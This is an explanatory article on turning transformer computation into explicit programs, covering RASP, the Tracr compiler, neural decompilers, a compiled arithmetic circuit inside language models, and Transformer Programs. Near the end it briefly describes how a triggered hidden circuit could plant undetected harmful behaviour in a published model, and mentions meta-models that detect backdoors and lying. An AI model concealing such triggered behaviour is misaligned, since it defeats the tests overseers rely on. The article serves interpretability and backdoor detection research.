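# Compiling and decompiling transformers: can learned computation be turned into explicit programs?

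## What compiling and decompiling a transformer mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and outputs predictions, usually about the next token. Its architecture fixes a series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. The weights, millions to trillions of numbers used in these operations, determine what the network computes. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer, by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step to improve the predictions.

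Compiling a transformer means finding weights that carry out a written program. Decompiling one means recovering a program that a person can read from its weights. Decompiling belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. At present, anyone who uses a capable network relies on a system that no one can check line by line. If people could turn trained networks into explicit programs, they might be able to use learned systems for now and later replace them with code that engineers can inspect. Some proposals to replace networks with verified code are based on this hope.

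### One short sequence through a transformer

A toy network illustrates the parts of a transformer. Its vocabulary is the letters a and b, and after the last letter of a string, it must output whether the string contains at least one b. The input is "a b a".

The first step is the embedding, which turns each token into a vector. In the toy, a vector has five numbers. The first is 1 for the letter a, the second is 1 for the letter b, and the other three start at zero, so the last letter of the input, a, becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used 512 learned numbers per token in its base model. It also added a vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the architecture represents order. The toy doesn't need one, since order doesn't matter to its task.

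After the embedding step, each position carries a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key scores how well the two match, and the scores set how much of each value the head brings over:

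$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The mask $M$ is minus infinity for later positions, which gives them zero weight, and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the model's weights.

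In the toy example, $d_k$ is 4. Every query is (2, 0, 0, 0), the key for b is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the key for a is all zeros. The value is 1 for b and 0 for a. The head computes the following at the third position.

| Token | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1065 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.7870 | 1 | 0.7870 |
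| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1065 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.787, and a final output matrix adds it to the third number of the stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the attention weights as picking out addresses and the output as the weighted average of their contents. Queries and keys alone determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what information it carries, so researchers can study the two separately.

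The MLP comes next and works on each position separately. In the original transformer, its formula is $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. It multiplies the input by a matrix, adds constants, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds constants again. The intermediate numbers are the neurons, and the toy has two. One computes $\max(0, s - 0.5)$ and the other $\max(0, 0.5 - s)$, where $s$ is the 0.787 from the head, so their values are 0.287 and 0. The MLP then uses the second matrix to multiply both by ten and adds the results to the last two slots of the stream, which is now (1, 0, 0.787, 2.87, 0).

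The unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score (a logit) for each possible output. In the toy, it copies the vector's last two numbers, 2.87 and 0, as the scores for "yes" and "no". A softmax over these scores gives "yes" a probability of about 95%.

Real transformers stack many such layers (GPT-3 has 96), with several heads in each, and they include a step that the toy omits. Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of the stream vector, divides by its spread, and rescales with learned constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

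$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

The division makes it hard to write the computation as a sum of separate parts, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) replace the division with multiplication by a constant, which is legitimate only where the replacement barely changes the model's output.

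### Why trained weights are hard to read

The toy is readable because each of its five slots has a label. A trained network has no such labels, and the individual coordinates of its residual stream may not be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the network's behaviour, so no single coordinate has special status. A feature of the input corresponds to a direction across many coordinates, and each coordinate takes part in many features.

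MLP neurons looked more promising because the cut-off at zero acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with neurons. Some features do, but in large language models, neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare, and many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies one possible explanation, called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

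Elhage and colleagues used a very small network to test whether a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It receives 20 artificial features $x$, compresses them to 5 numbers with a matrix $W$, and tries to rebuild them as $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They found that the network keeps only the five most important features if ReLU is removed or if all features are usually present. As they made the features sparser, meaning more often zero, the network with ReLU represented more and more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular.

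The smallest version had five features in two dimensions. With each feature absent 90% of the time, the network arranged them as a pentagon. In an ideal pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature has the value 1, each neighbour reads as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 even though it is absent. The two directions on the far side read as −0.81, which the cut-off removes. A bias of −0.31 also removes the false readings at the neighbours, leaving only the feature that is present. But if two features with one direction between them are present at once, the absent feature in the middle reads 0.62 and the two real ones read 0.19 each. After the bias and the cut-off, only the absent feature is left. The scheme therefore works well when such coincidences are rare.

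High-dimensional spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The demand for room is also greater. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension available to carry their outputs.

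It is uncertain how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks, and the 2022 paper itself calls this very unclear. Chris Olah, who worked on that paper, returned to the problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), which treats the weights that arise from such overlap as a central issue in moving from explaining one output on one input to reasoning about the model in general.

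### Causal interventions and circuits

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. At the last position of the toy, an observer could tell with certainty from the first two numbers of the stream whether the final letter was a or b. But setting both numbers to zero after the head has run doesn't change the answer, while setting the third number to zero instead changes it to "no".

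These tests are causal interventions, in which researchers change an internal quantity, run the rest of the network, and compare the outputs. They often replace the quantity with a value recorded on a different input rather than with zero, so that the network stays closer to states it could reach without intervention. Either way, the result holds for the inputs tested, and extending it to other inputs is an inference.

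A circuit is the subset of a transformer's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. Researchers find it by removing everything that makes no difference to that behaviour. In the toy example, the circuit is the head and the two neurons. A circuit is still not a program, and a diagram of this one would show where the computation happens but not what rule it follows. Huang and colleagues also point out that the circuits researchers find this way usually fit particular input lengths and templates, and don't directly give an algorithm that works for any length.

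### The analogy with software, and its limit

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into machine code that a processor can run. A decompiler translates machine code back into something like source code. It usually can't restore the original, because compilation discards variable names, comments and some of the structure. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extends the comparison to neural networks, describing the weights as a kind of binary program and the architecture as the virtual machine that runs it.

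Compiling fits the analogy well. The toy is itself a program compiled by hand, from the rule "yes if the string contains a b", and it even has a bug. For a string with $k$ b's among $N$ letters, the head's output is

$$s = \frac{e^2 k}{e^2 k + (N - k)}$$

and the answer is "yes" only if this exceeds 0.5, that is, if $e^2 k > N - k$. Since $e^2$ is about 7.389, a single b can outweigh seven a's but not eight. On a nine-letter string with one b the head's output falls to 0.48 and the network answers "no". Working compilers avoid this particular trap with hard attention, which gives no weight at all to tokens that don't match. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), transformers compiled from RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's, have only hard attention, and their weights have a different distribution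 from those that training produces. Success at reading compiled weights is therefore weak evidence about reading trained ones.

Decompiling a trained transformer differs from decompiling ordinary software because the transformer never had source code. Ordinary software starts as a reasonably compact program that a programmer organised into functions and variables. Training rewards good predictions, whether or not the network's computation divides into parts that a person could name. With no original source for comparison, we can check a recovered program only against the network's behaviour, and there is no guarantee that a short program exists.

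### Faithfulness, coverage and length

An extracted program should match the network on a known and preferably large share of the network's inputs, and it should be short enough to read. The toy example is simple enough that we can compare several candidate programs for it.

| Candidate program | Agreement with the toy network | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if the string contains a b | All strings up to eight letters; fails on longer ones where b is rare | One line |
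| "Yes" if 7.389 × (number of b's) exceeds the number of a's | All strings | One line |
| A table of every string up to 20 letters with the network's answer | All strings up to 20 letters; no answer beyond | 2,097,150 lines |

A program is faithful if it agrees with the network, including where the network is wrong. The program in the first row solves the task perfectly, so it doesn't accurately describe a network that makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the fraction of inputs on which the program's top prediction equals the network's at every position that counted in training. They accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90%. That threshold is reasonable for showing that a mechanism has been found, but low for a program meant to replace the network.

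A match score also means little unless we know its coverage, that is, which inputs were tested. The first program disagrees with the network on 210 of the 1,048,576 possible 20-letter strings, so a random sample would put agreement at about 99.98%. Yet the program is wrong on every 20-letter string with exactly one b. Coverage is a much bigger problem for language models. A program might reproduce how a model adds two-digit numbers without explaining anything else the model does, whereas a program for the whole model would have to cover every text that anyone could type in.

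Length needs its own test because a program of unlimited length can easily pass the other two. The lookup table passes them for short strings, and the weights themselves, written out as one enormous formula, pass them for all inputs. Huang and colleagues prove that any transformer in the style of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) has an equivalent program in their variant of RASP if layer normalization can be replaced exactly by a linear step, and they show how to build the program from the weights. This program can also be very long, because it needs a variable for each path that information can take through the layers. With two variables at the input and $H$ heads per layer, the first layer brings the count to $2H + 3$. For eight heads that is 19, and repeating the same step gives 172 after two layers and about 1.1 million after six. To make the program readable, they then delete whatever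 they can while keeping a high match with the original transformer, so the shorter program may be less faithful.

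## RASP and Tracr: writing a program and compiling it into weights

Compiling a program into weights is easier than recovering a program from weights, because the programmer knows what every number is for. It requires a language in which a transformer can run every program. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) for this purpose in *Thinking Like Transformers*. They took the idea from recurrent neural networks, an older architecture that reads one token at a time and behaves somewhat like a finite state machine. Researchers had used that resemblance to extract automata from trained recurrent networks, but transformers had no comparable abstract model.

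### How RASP mirrors a transformer

A RASP program works on sequences that are as long as the input. It starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each line builds a new value from existing ones, and the last line gives the output.

| RASP | What it does | Part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | Supply the input and its positions | Embeddings |
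| Elementwise operations | Compute a new value at each position from values at the same position | MLP |
| `select` | Compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition | Queries and keys of an attention head |
| `aggregate` | Averages, for each position, the values at the positions marked for it | Values and output of an attention head |

RASP excludes operations that a transformer can't perform. It has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The condition in `select` can involve only two positions at a time, because an attention score depends on one query and one key.

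RASP restricts elementwise operations much less. A programmer can use any function in them, which Weiss and colleagues justify with a theorem that a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function. One short line of RASP may therefore need a very large MLP.

### A program that counts x's

The following program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

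```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is an elementwise operation that gives 1, 0, 1, 0 on the input "x a x b". In the second line, each position selects every position whose index is no larger than its own, which means itself and everything before it. The third line averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions selected | Average of `is_x` |
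|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 |
| 2 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2 |

An attention head outputs an average, so it can compute fractions more easily than counts. RASP's `selector_width` operation returns the number of positions selected, and Weiss and colleagues build it from averages. They put a marker token at the start of the input and make the head attend to it as well as to the selected tokens. If the marker has the value 1 and all other tokens have the value 0, a head that selects $w$ tokens besides the marker outputs $1/(1+w)$, and an MLP can recover $w$ from that. Counting without a marker takes a second head.

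### What training found on the same tasks

A RASP program implies a number of layers and attention heads for the transformer that runs it. Each aggregation needs an attention head in a later layer than the results it depends on. Reversing a string, for example, takes two layers with one head each. The first head computes the string's length by averaging a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1 divided by the length. The second head can then use the length to find, for each position, the token equally far from the other end.

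Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, including sorting, counting how often each token occurs, and checking whether parentheses balance. For each task, they trained four transformers of the predicted size on inputs and correct outputs alone. The best of the four reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth, listing the tokens by frequency. The predicted sizes were therefore large enough, or nearly large enough, for the tasks.

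They also trained smaller transformers to see whether the predicted sizes were larger than necessary. The table gives average accuracies in percent. "Double histogram" is the task of counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does.

| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
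| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Parentheses, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Parentheses, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

For reversing and the double histogram, the program's size looks close to the real minimum. The evidence is much weaker for parentheses, where the smaller networks lost only a few points of accuracy. Sorting didn't need the second layer. The RASP program uses two rounds of attention, one to work out where each token belongs and one to move it there. The one-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the whole input, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that they had learned something like bucket sort. Because the alphabet was small, each position could work out its own output from how often each letter occurred.

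Of the eight trained transformers, only the one that counted tokens with a start marker had the attention patterns its RASP program specifies. The one that reversed strings matched in part. Its second head attended to the opposite end of the string, as in the program, but its first head attended mostly to the last position instead of averaging over the whole string, so it probably computed the length another way. The other six didn't match.

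In a final experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on sorting, the double histogram and listing tokens by frequency, adding a penalty for attention patterns that differed from the RASP program's. All three networks exceeded 99% accuracy, with patterns close to the intended ones. So these transformers could run the RASP programs and could learn them, but only when training specified where to attend.

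### How Tracr turns the program into weights

RASP's compiler worked out only the number of layers and heads a program needed. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that produces every weight. They wanted transformers with known mechanisms for testing interpretability tools, because nobody can check a tool's explanation of an ordinary network without knowing the correct one.

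Tracr first represents the program as a graph. In the x-counting program, `tokens` feeds into `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed into `frac_prevs`. Tracr then lists every value each variable could take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance.

The compiler needs these lists to decide how to store each variable in the residual stream. A categorical variable gets one slot for every possible value, with a 1 in the slot for its current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single slot that holds the number. In the example, `tokens` and `indices` are categorical while `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical. With the vocabulary a, b, c and x, the stream has 14 slots. Twelve hold the input, including a slot for the start marker and one that is always 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each variable keeps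 its own slots through every layer, even those that don't use it.

Tracr next translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. The line that defines `is_x` becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, writing 1 into the `is_x` slot if the token is x and 0 otherwise. For a function of two categorical variables, the MLP's first layer encodes every pair of values and its second looks up the answer. If the input is a number, the first layer finds which of many narrow ranges it falls in and the second gives the output for that range, so the result is approximate. The possible input values are known in advance, so Tracr places the ranges around them to keep the error small.

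The other two lines become one attention head. Tracr builds a matrix that scores each pair of positions 1 if `select` marks it and 0 otherwise. The start marker gets 1/2, which is lower than the score of any selected token but higher than the rest, so the head attends to it when nothing is selected. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 before the softmax. On "x a x b", the head computes the following at position 2.

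| Token | Score | Score × 100 | Weight | `is_x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1/2 | 50 | about 10⁻²² | 0 |
| x | 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0 |

The weighted sum is 2/3, as it should be, and the head writes it into the `frac_prevs` slot. This is ordinary soft attention, but the scores are so large that it behaves like hard attention. A matching token outweighs a non-matching one by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, whereas the factor in the previous section's toy network was about 7.

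Tracr still has to arrange the parts in layers. It finds the longest chain of operations leading to each part, which limits how early the part can come, and uses rules of thumb to fit independent parts into the same layer. The resulting network always works but isn't always the smallest possible. In the example, the MLP has to come before the attention head, but Tracr's transformers always start with attention, so the compiled network has an attention layer that does nothing, the MLP for `is_x`, the attention layer for `frac_prevs`, and a final MLP that does nothing. Simple programs still compile into very shallow networks, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) observes for programs that reverse or copy a string.

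Until the last step, Tracr works in an intermediate language where every slot has a name, similar to the assembly code that an ordinary compiler produces before machine code. The last step drops the names and fills in the matrices of a standard transformer without layer normalization.

Some RASP programs have to be changed before they can be compiled. RASP lets a programmer join two selections with "or", which a single attention head generally can't do. Adding the two score matrices gives a score of 1 to tokens that meet one condition and 2 to tokens that meet both. After the multiplication by 100, a token that meets both conditions takes almost all the weight, although "or" should weight all the selected tokens equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the variables involved have separate slots, no other choice of scores works except in special cases. A programmer can get around this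 by first merging variables into pairs, but that takes more slots. Two variables with ten values each need 20 slots separately and 100 as a pair. With changes like this, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

A bigger limitation is that RASP programs output definite values, whereas a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and many of its components only make some tokens a little more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues think a later version could handle this, but they also write that "we will likely never compile fully featured language models in Tracr." Weiss and colleagues had given the basic reason two years earlier. A compiler needs someone to write the program first, and they didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. If a readable program for a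 language model exists, someone will have to extract it from a trained network.

### Compressed models and faithfulness

Tracr's networks use more dimensions than they need. Real networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions, and Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks do the same. They added a matrix that compresses what each layer writes to the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and used the same matrix in reverse whenever a layer reads from the stream. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only this matrix to reproduce both the compiled network's final output and the output of every layer.

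The x-counting network could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing any worse. At 8 dimensions, the slot for the letter x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` each had mostly separate dimensions. The network had dropped the slots for a, b and c, which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. This overlap agrees with the results from toy models of superposition, since only one position slot is ever active at a time. The slots for x and `is_x` also overlapped somewhat, presumably because they carry almost the same information.

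The second test was a sorting program. For each number in the input, it counts how many others are smaller, stores this count as the number's target position, and moves the number there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position. The compiled network used one slot for each possible target, while the compressed one seemed to store the target as a single number.

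This change happened even though training adjusted only one matrix and penalised departures from the original layers. After it, the RASP source no longer described the compressed network exactly, although the two behaved almost identically. Anyone who used the source code to check an interpretability tool's answers about that network could mark a correct answer as wrong.

### Reading compiled weights back

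A compiler can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as anyone wants, so another neural network can be trained on them to translate weights back into programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did this with about 533,000 pairs. They generated random programs by repeatedly choosing a RASP function, filling its inputs from the available variables, and adding the result to those variables. They threw out programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or quickly. The remaining programs had 5 to 12 lines, and their compiled versions had 8 to 42 weight matrices.

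Their decompiler is itself a transformer, modelled on OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper. It takes in each weight matrix as one long vector, along with a label for the matrix's role and place in the network, and writes out the program piece by piece. On 1,000 new programs from the same generator, it reproduced about 30% exactly when given the correct earlier pieces at every step, and 26% when it had to use its own earlier output. Many of its inexact programs still worked, and in the second setting its code behaved the same as the original in 73% of cases. In one example, the original took the absolute value of a variable, while the decompiler's version replaced negative values with zero. The two lines were equivalent because the variable was a count and could never be negative.

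The share of exact matches understates the decompiler's skill, because different programs can compile to identical weights, and no decompiler could then tell which one produced them. The 73% figure, however, may overstate its skill. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their random programs on 1,000 inputs, about 60% behaved the same as at least one other program in the sample, so the decompiler had far fewer distinct behaviours to tell apart than the number of programs suggests.

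A year earlier, in the Cambridge master's thesis *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) had trained a similar decompiler that predicted up to 73% of the individual tokens in a program correctly. Thurnherr and Riesen's figure is also 73%, but token accuracy is a much weaker measure. If errors were independent, a decompiler with 73% token accuracy would get an entire 20-token program right about once in 500 attempts.

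Baker also explains that compiled weights are easy to decompile because Tracr follows fixed rules. Most of the weights are zero, every variable has its own slots, and each selection in the source has its own attention head. An ordinary program, with no learning involved, could therefore turn Tracr's weights back into RASP, but it would be useless on anything that Tracr hadn't compiled. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that trained weights are dense and have no visible order.

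Size is another obstacle, because Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, a language model with 3 billion parameters would need a decompiler with 3 trillion. They add that even a correct RASP program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person several minutes to understand.

Other researchers have trained networks to extract less than a whole program from another network. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained one on the weights of about 4,000 image classifiers to detect whether someone had planted a hidden trigger in them. Langosco and colleagues published another architecture in 2024, and *Meta-Models* (2024) extends it to language models, where it reads internal activations to recognise behaviour such as lying. It outputs a description of what the model is doing,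 which an engineer couldn't run in the model's place.

Researchers have also tried to make the targets harder. Besides plain compiled networks, Baker built a set with compressed residual streams and a set trained from scratch to match compiled networks, both in their final answers and in the output of each block. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes two benchmarks. TracrBench has 121 RASP programs. InterpBench has 86 and replaces Tracr's simple compression with strict interchange intervention training. This trains a new network to react as the compiled one does when researchers swap in internal values from another input, so its weights come from training but its mechanism is still known.

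This gives a fairer test than raw Tracr output, but people chose the mechanism these networks learned. The networks therefore can't show what a decompiler would have to recover from one that learned its own method, as the one-layer sorters did. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum for any interpretability tool, and the same seems right for InterpBench.

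### Compiling a calculator into a language model

It may be possible to compile one skill into an existing language model even if nobody can compile a whole model. Earlier attempts used training to connect the compiled part to the model. In 2024, Weng and colleagues attached compiled modules to language models through trained connections, and in 2025, Vergara-Browne and Soto trained a model to imitate a Tracr program inside part of its residual stream. *A CPU Inside an LLM*, a November 2026 preprint by Sah, an independent researcher, uses no training. Sah compiled addition, subtraction and multiplication of whole numbers of up to six digits into two openly available models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuit doesn't multiply when the result would be too long, and it doesn't divide. In other work from November 2026, language models wrote the weights themselves.

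Sah uses Tracr's basic idea of giving the program its own slots in the residual stream, but a pretrained model has none to spare. When Sah cleared space inside Granite's existing stream, the arithmetic worked but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 14 to over 1,700. Sah therefore widened Granite's stream from 2,560 numbers per position to 3,700, and Qwen's to 5,115. The original weights neither read the new slots nor write to them.

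Tracr could leave out normalization, but Sah had to account for it because both models divide each stream vector by the root mean square of its entries before every layer. Adding mostly empty slots lowers the mean square, which makes the old entries too large after the division. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the old entries by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$, where $d$ is the old width and $K$ is the number of new slots. Without the correction, Qwen's score on a set of science questions fell from 93% to 39%.

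The division also damages the compiled program. If a slot holds the number $x$, the next layer receives $\lambda x$, and the factor $\lambda$ can differ more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. Sah's solution is to keep a reference slot that holds 1. Normalization turns it into $\lambda$, so dividing one slot by the other gives $x$ again. An MLP has no division, but the ones in these models can multiply two readings of the stream after passing one of them through a function called SiLU, defined as $\text{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$. Sah uses the identity

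$$\frac{12}{\pi^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\text{SiLU}(-e^{u}r)\,(-e^{u}v)\,du = \frac{v}{r}$$

where $r$ is the reference reading and $v$ the reading to correct. Substituting $t = e^u r$ turns the left side into $v/r$ times a fixed integral that cancels the constant in front. A few dozen neurons, each with a different value of $u$, approximate the integral by a sum, and with the spacing that Sah chose, the error from using separate points is less than one part in 100,000. When Sah replaced this arrangement with neurons at a single scale, Granite's arithmetic accuracy fell from 97% to 8%.

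Sah tested both models on 1,200 arithmetic problems. The models ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common for language models.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| First whole number in the answer correct, original model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| The same, with the compiled circuit | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Digits written while the circuit is active all correct | 99.2% | 100% |
| Correct under a strict check for stray decimals | 90.8% | 99.5% |
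| Non-zero weights added | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| Graphics card memory, before and after | 6.83 and 7.89 GiB | 7.94 and 10.65 GiB |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens, before and after | 96 and 130 ms | 291 and 434 ms |

Sah also compared the circuit with fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. Fine-tuning raised Granite's accuracy from 25% to 42% but lowered Qwen's from 74% to 62%, while the compiled circuit raised Granite's to 97% and Qwen's to nearly 100%. The circuit did not activate on any of 11,134 texts outside its domain, and performance on 4,392 reasoning and long-text questions hardly changed.

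Most of Granite's remaining errors occur when the learned model takes over again from the circuit. The circuit writes the right digits, and then Granite sometimes adds a decimal point and more digits. An early version of the circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time, although Granite normally handles numbers in chunks of up to three digits. The rest of the model did not process these unfamiliar tokens correctly, and accuracy on 60 word problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 cases that went from right to wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly. Sah fixed this by making the circuit write digits in Granite's usual chunks.

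Sah derives a limit on rounding errors that guarantees correct carries if the circuit runs in 32-bit precision. In BF16, the worst-case error is large enough to make a carry wrong, so Qwen's 100% test score in that format doesn't guarantee that the circuit is exact. Granite's digits were also all correct in 32-bit precision. The evaluation is Sah's own, and no one has checked the proofs by machine.

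The circuit adds less than 0.06% to the number of weights, but only if special code stores and runs the added part separately. When the models are saved in the ordinary way, with all the zeros filled in, Granite grows from 3.7 to 7.2 billion parameters and Qwen from 4.2 to 10.2 billion. The circuit also does only arithmetic with a fixed maximum length. A program that has to repeat a step until a condition is met doesn't fit in a single pass through the layers, however wide the model.

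Sah also warns that someone could hide harmful behaviour in a published model in the same way. Ordinary tests of the model's outputs would be unlikely to find it, because the circuit has no effect until its trigger appears. A decompiled program could likewise match such a model on every tested input and still be missing a part of it.

Sah's result proves that a transformer of this type, made somewhat wider, can hold a working multiplier alongside everything it learned from text. It doesn't show that training would produce one, and the original models' scores suggest that their training hadn't. The circuit runs in slots that the learned part never uses, so it also doesn't explain how Granite solves the problems it gets right without help. According to *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), RASP allows functions that a transformer can represent in theory but has difficulty learning,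 and a restricted version called RASP-L is meant to include only those that training finds easily. Finding out whether trained networks contain such programs requires examining the networks themselves, and Huang and colleagues have recovered short programs from small transformers that were trained rather than compiled.

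## Transformer Programs: networks trained so that they convert to code

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a transformer's weights can be turned into a readable program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the transformer before training so that any weights it could learn would correspond to a program. A fixed procedure then converts the trained network, which they call a Transformer Program, into Python.

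### Variables, matching rules and lookup tables

The residual stream of a Transformer Program holds named variables, each in its own slots, as it does in the networks that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr. It starts with the token, the position and a constant 1, and every component adds one new variable. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and a numerical variable holds a whole number.

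A categorical attention head learns which variables to use as its query, key and value, and a matching rule that pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value. Each position attends to the nearest matching position, or to the start marker if there is no match, and copies a value from there. A numerical head uses the same kind of rule but adds up the values at all matching positions. If the value is 1 at every position, the sum is the number of matches.

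An MLP takes two variables and outputs a category. It has a limited number of possible inputs, so the conversion procedure runs it on all of them and prints the results as a lookup table.

The last step is a linear classifier, which has a learned weight for every combination of a variable's value and a possible answer. For a numerical variable, it multiplies the number by a weight instead. It adds up the weights that apply and these products for each answer, then outputs the answer with the highest total. The weights stay ordinary decimal numbers, which the Python program loads from a separate file.

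Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it can't switch a head directly from one variable to another. During training, each head therefore uses a mixture of all the options. Option $i$ has a learned score $z_i$ and gets the weight

$$p_i = \frac{\exp((z_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((z_j+g_j)/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is random noise that makes the network try different options, and $\tau$ is called the temperature. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over the course of training. Without the noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at the start, and by the end the first option has practically all the weight. The conversion procedure then keeps only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

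### Tracing an extracted program

One of the tasks uses sequences of alternating letters and numbers, such as "a 1 b 2 b 2 a". After each letter, the network has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. Friedman and colleagues trained a network with two layers, one categorical head in each, and no MLPs. This is a shortened version of the code they extracted, with simpler names:

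```
def rule_1(here, there):
    if here in {1, 9}:
        return there == 0
    if here == 2:
        return there == 1
    # ... similar rules for the other positions

match_1 = select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1)
copied_1 = aggregate(match_1, tokens)

def rule_2(letter, copied):
    if letter == "a":
        return copied == "a"
    # ... similar rules for the other letters

match_2 = select_closest(copied_1, tokens, rule_2)
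copied_2 = aggregate(match_2, tokens)
```

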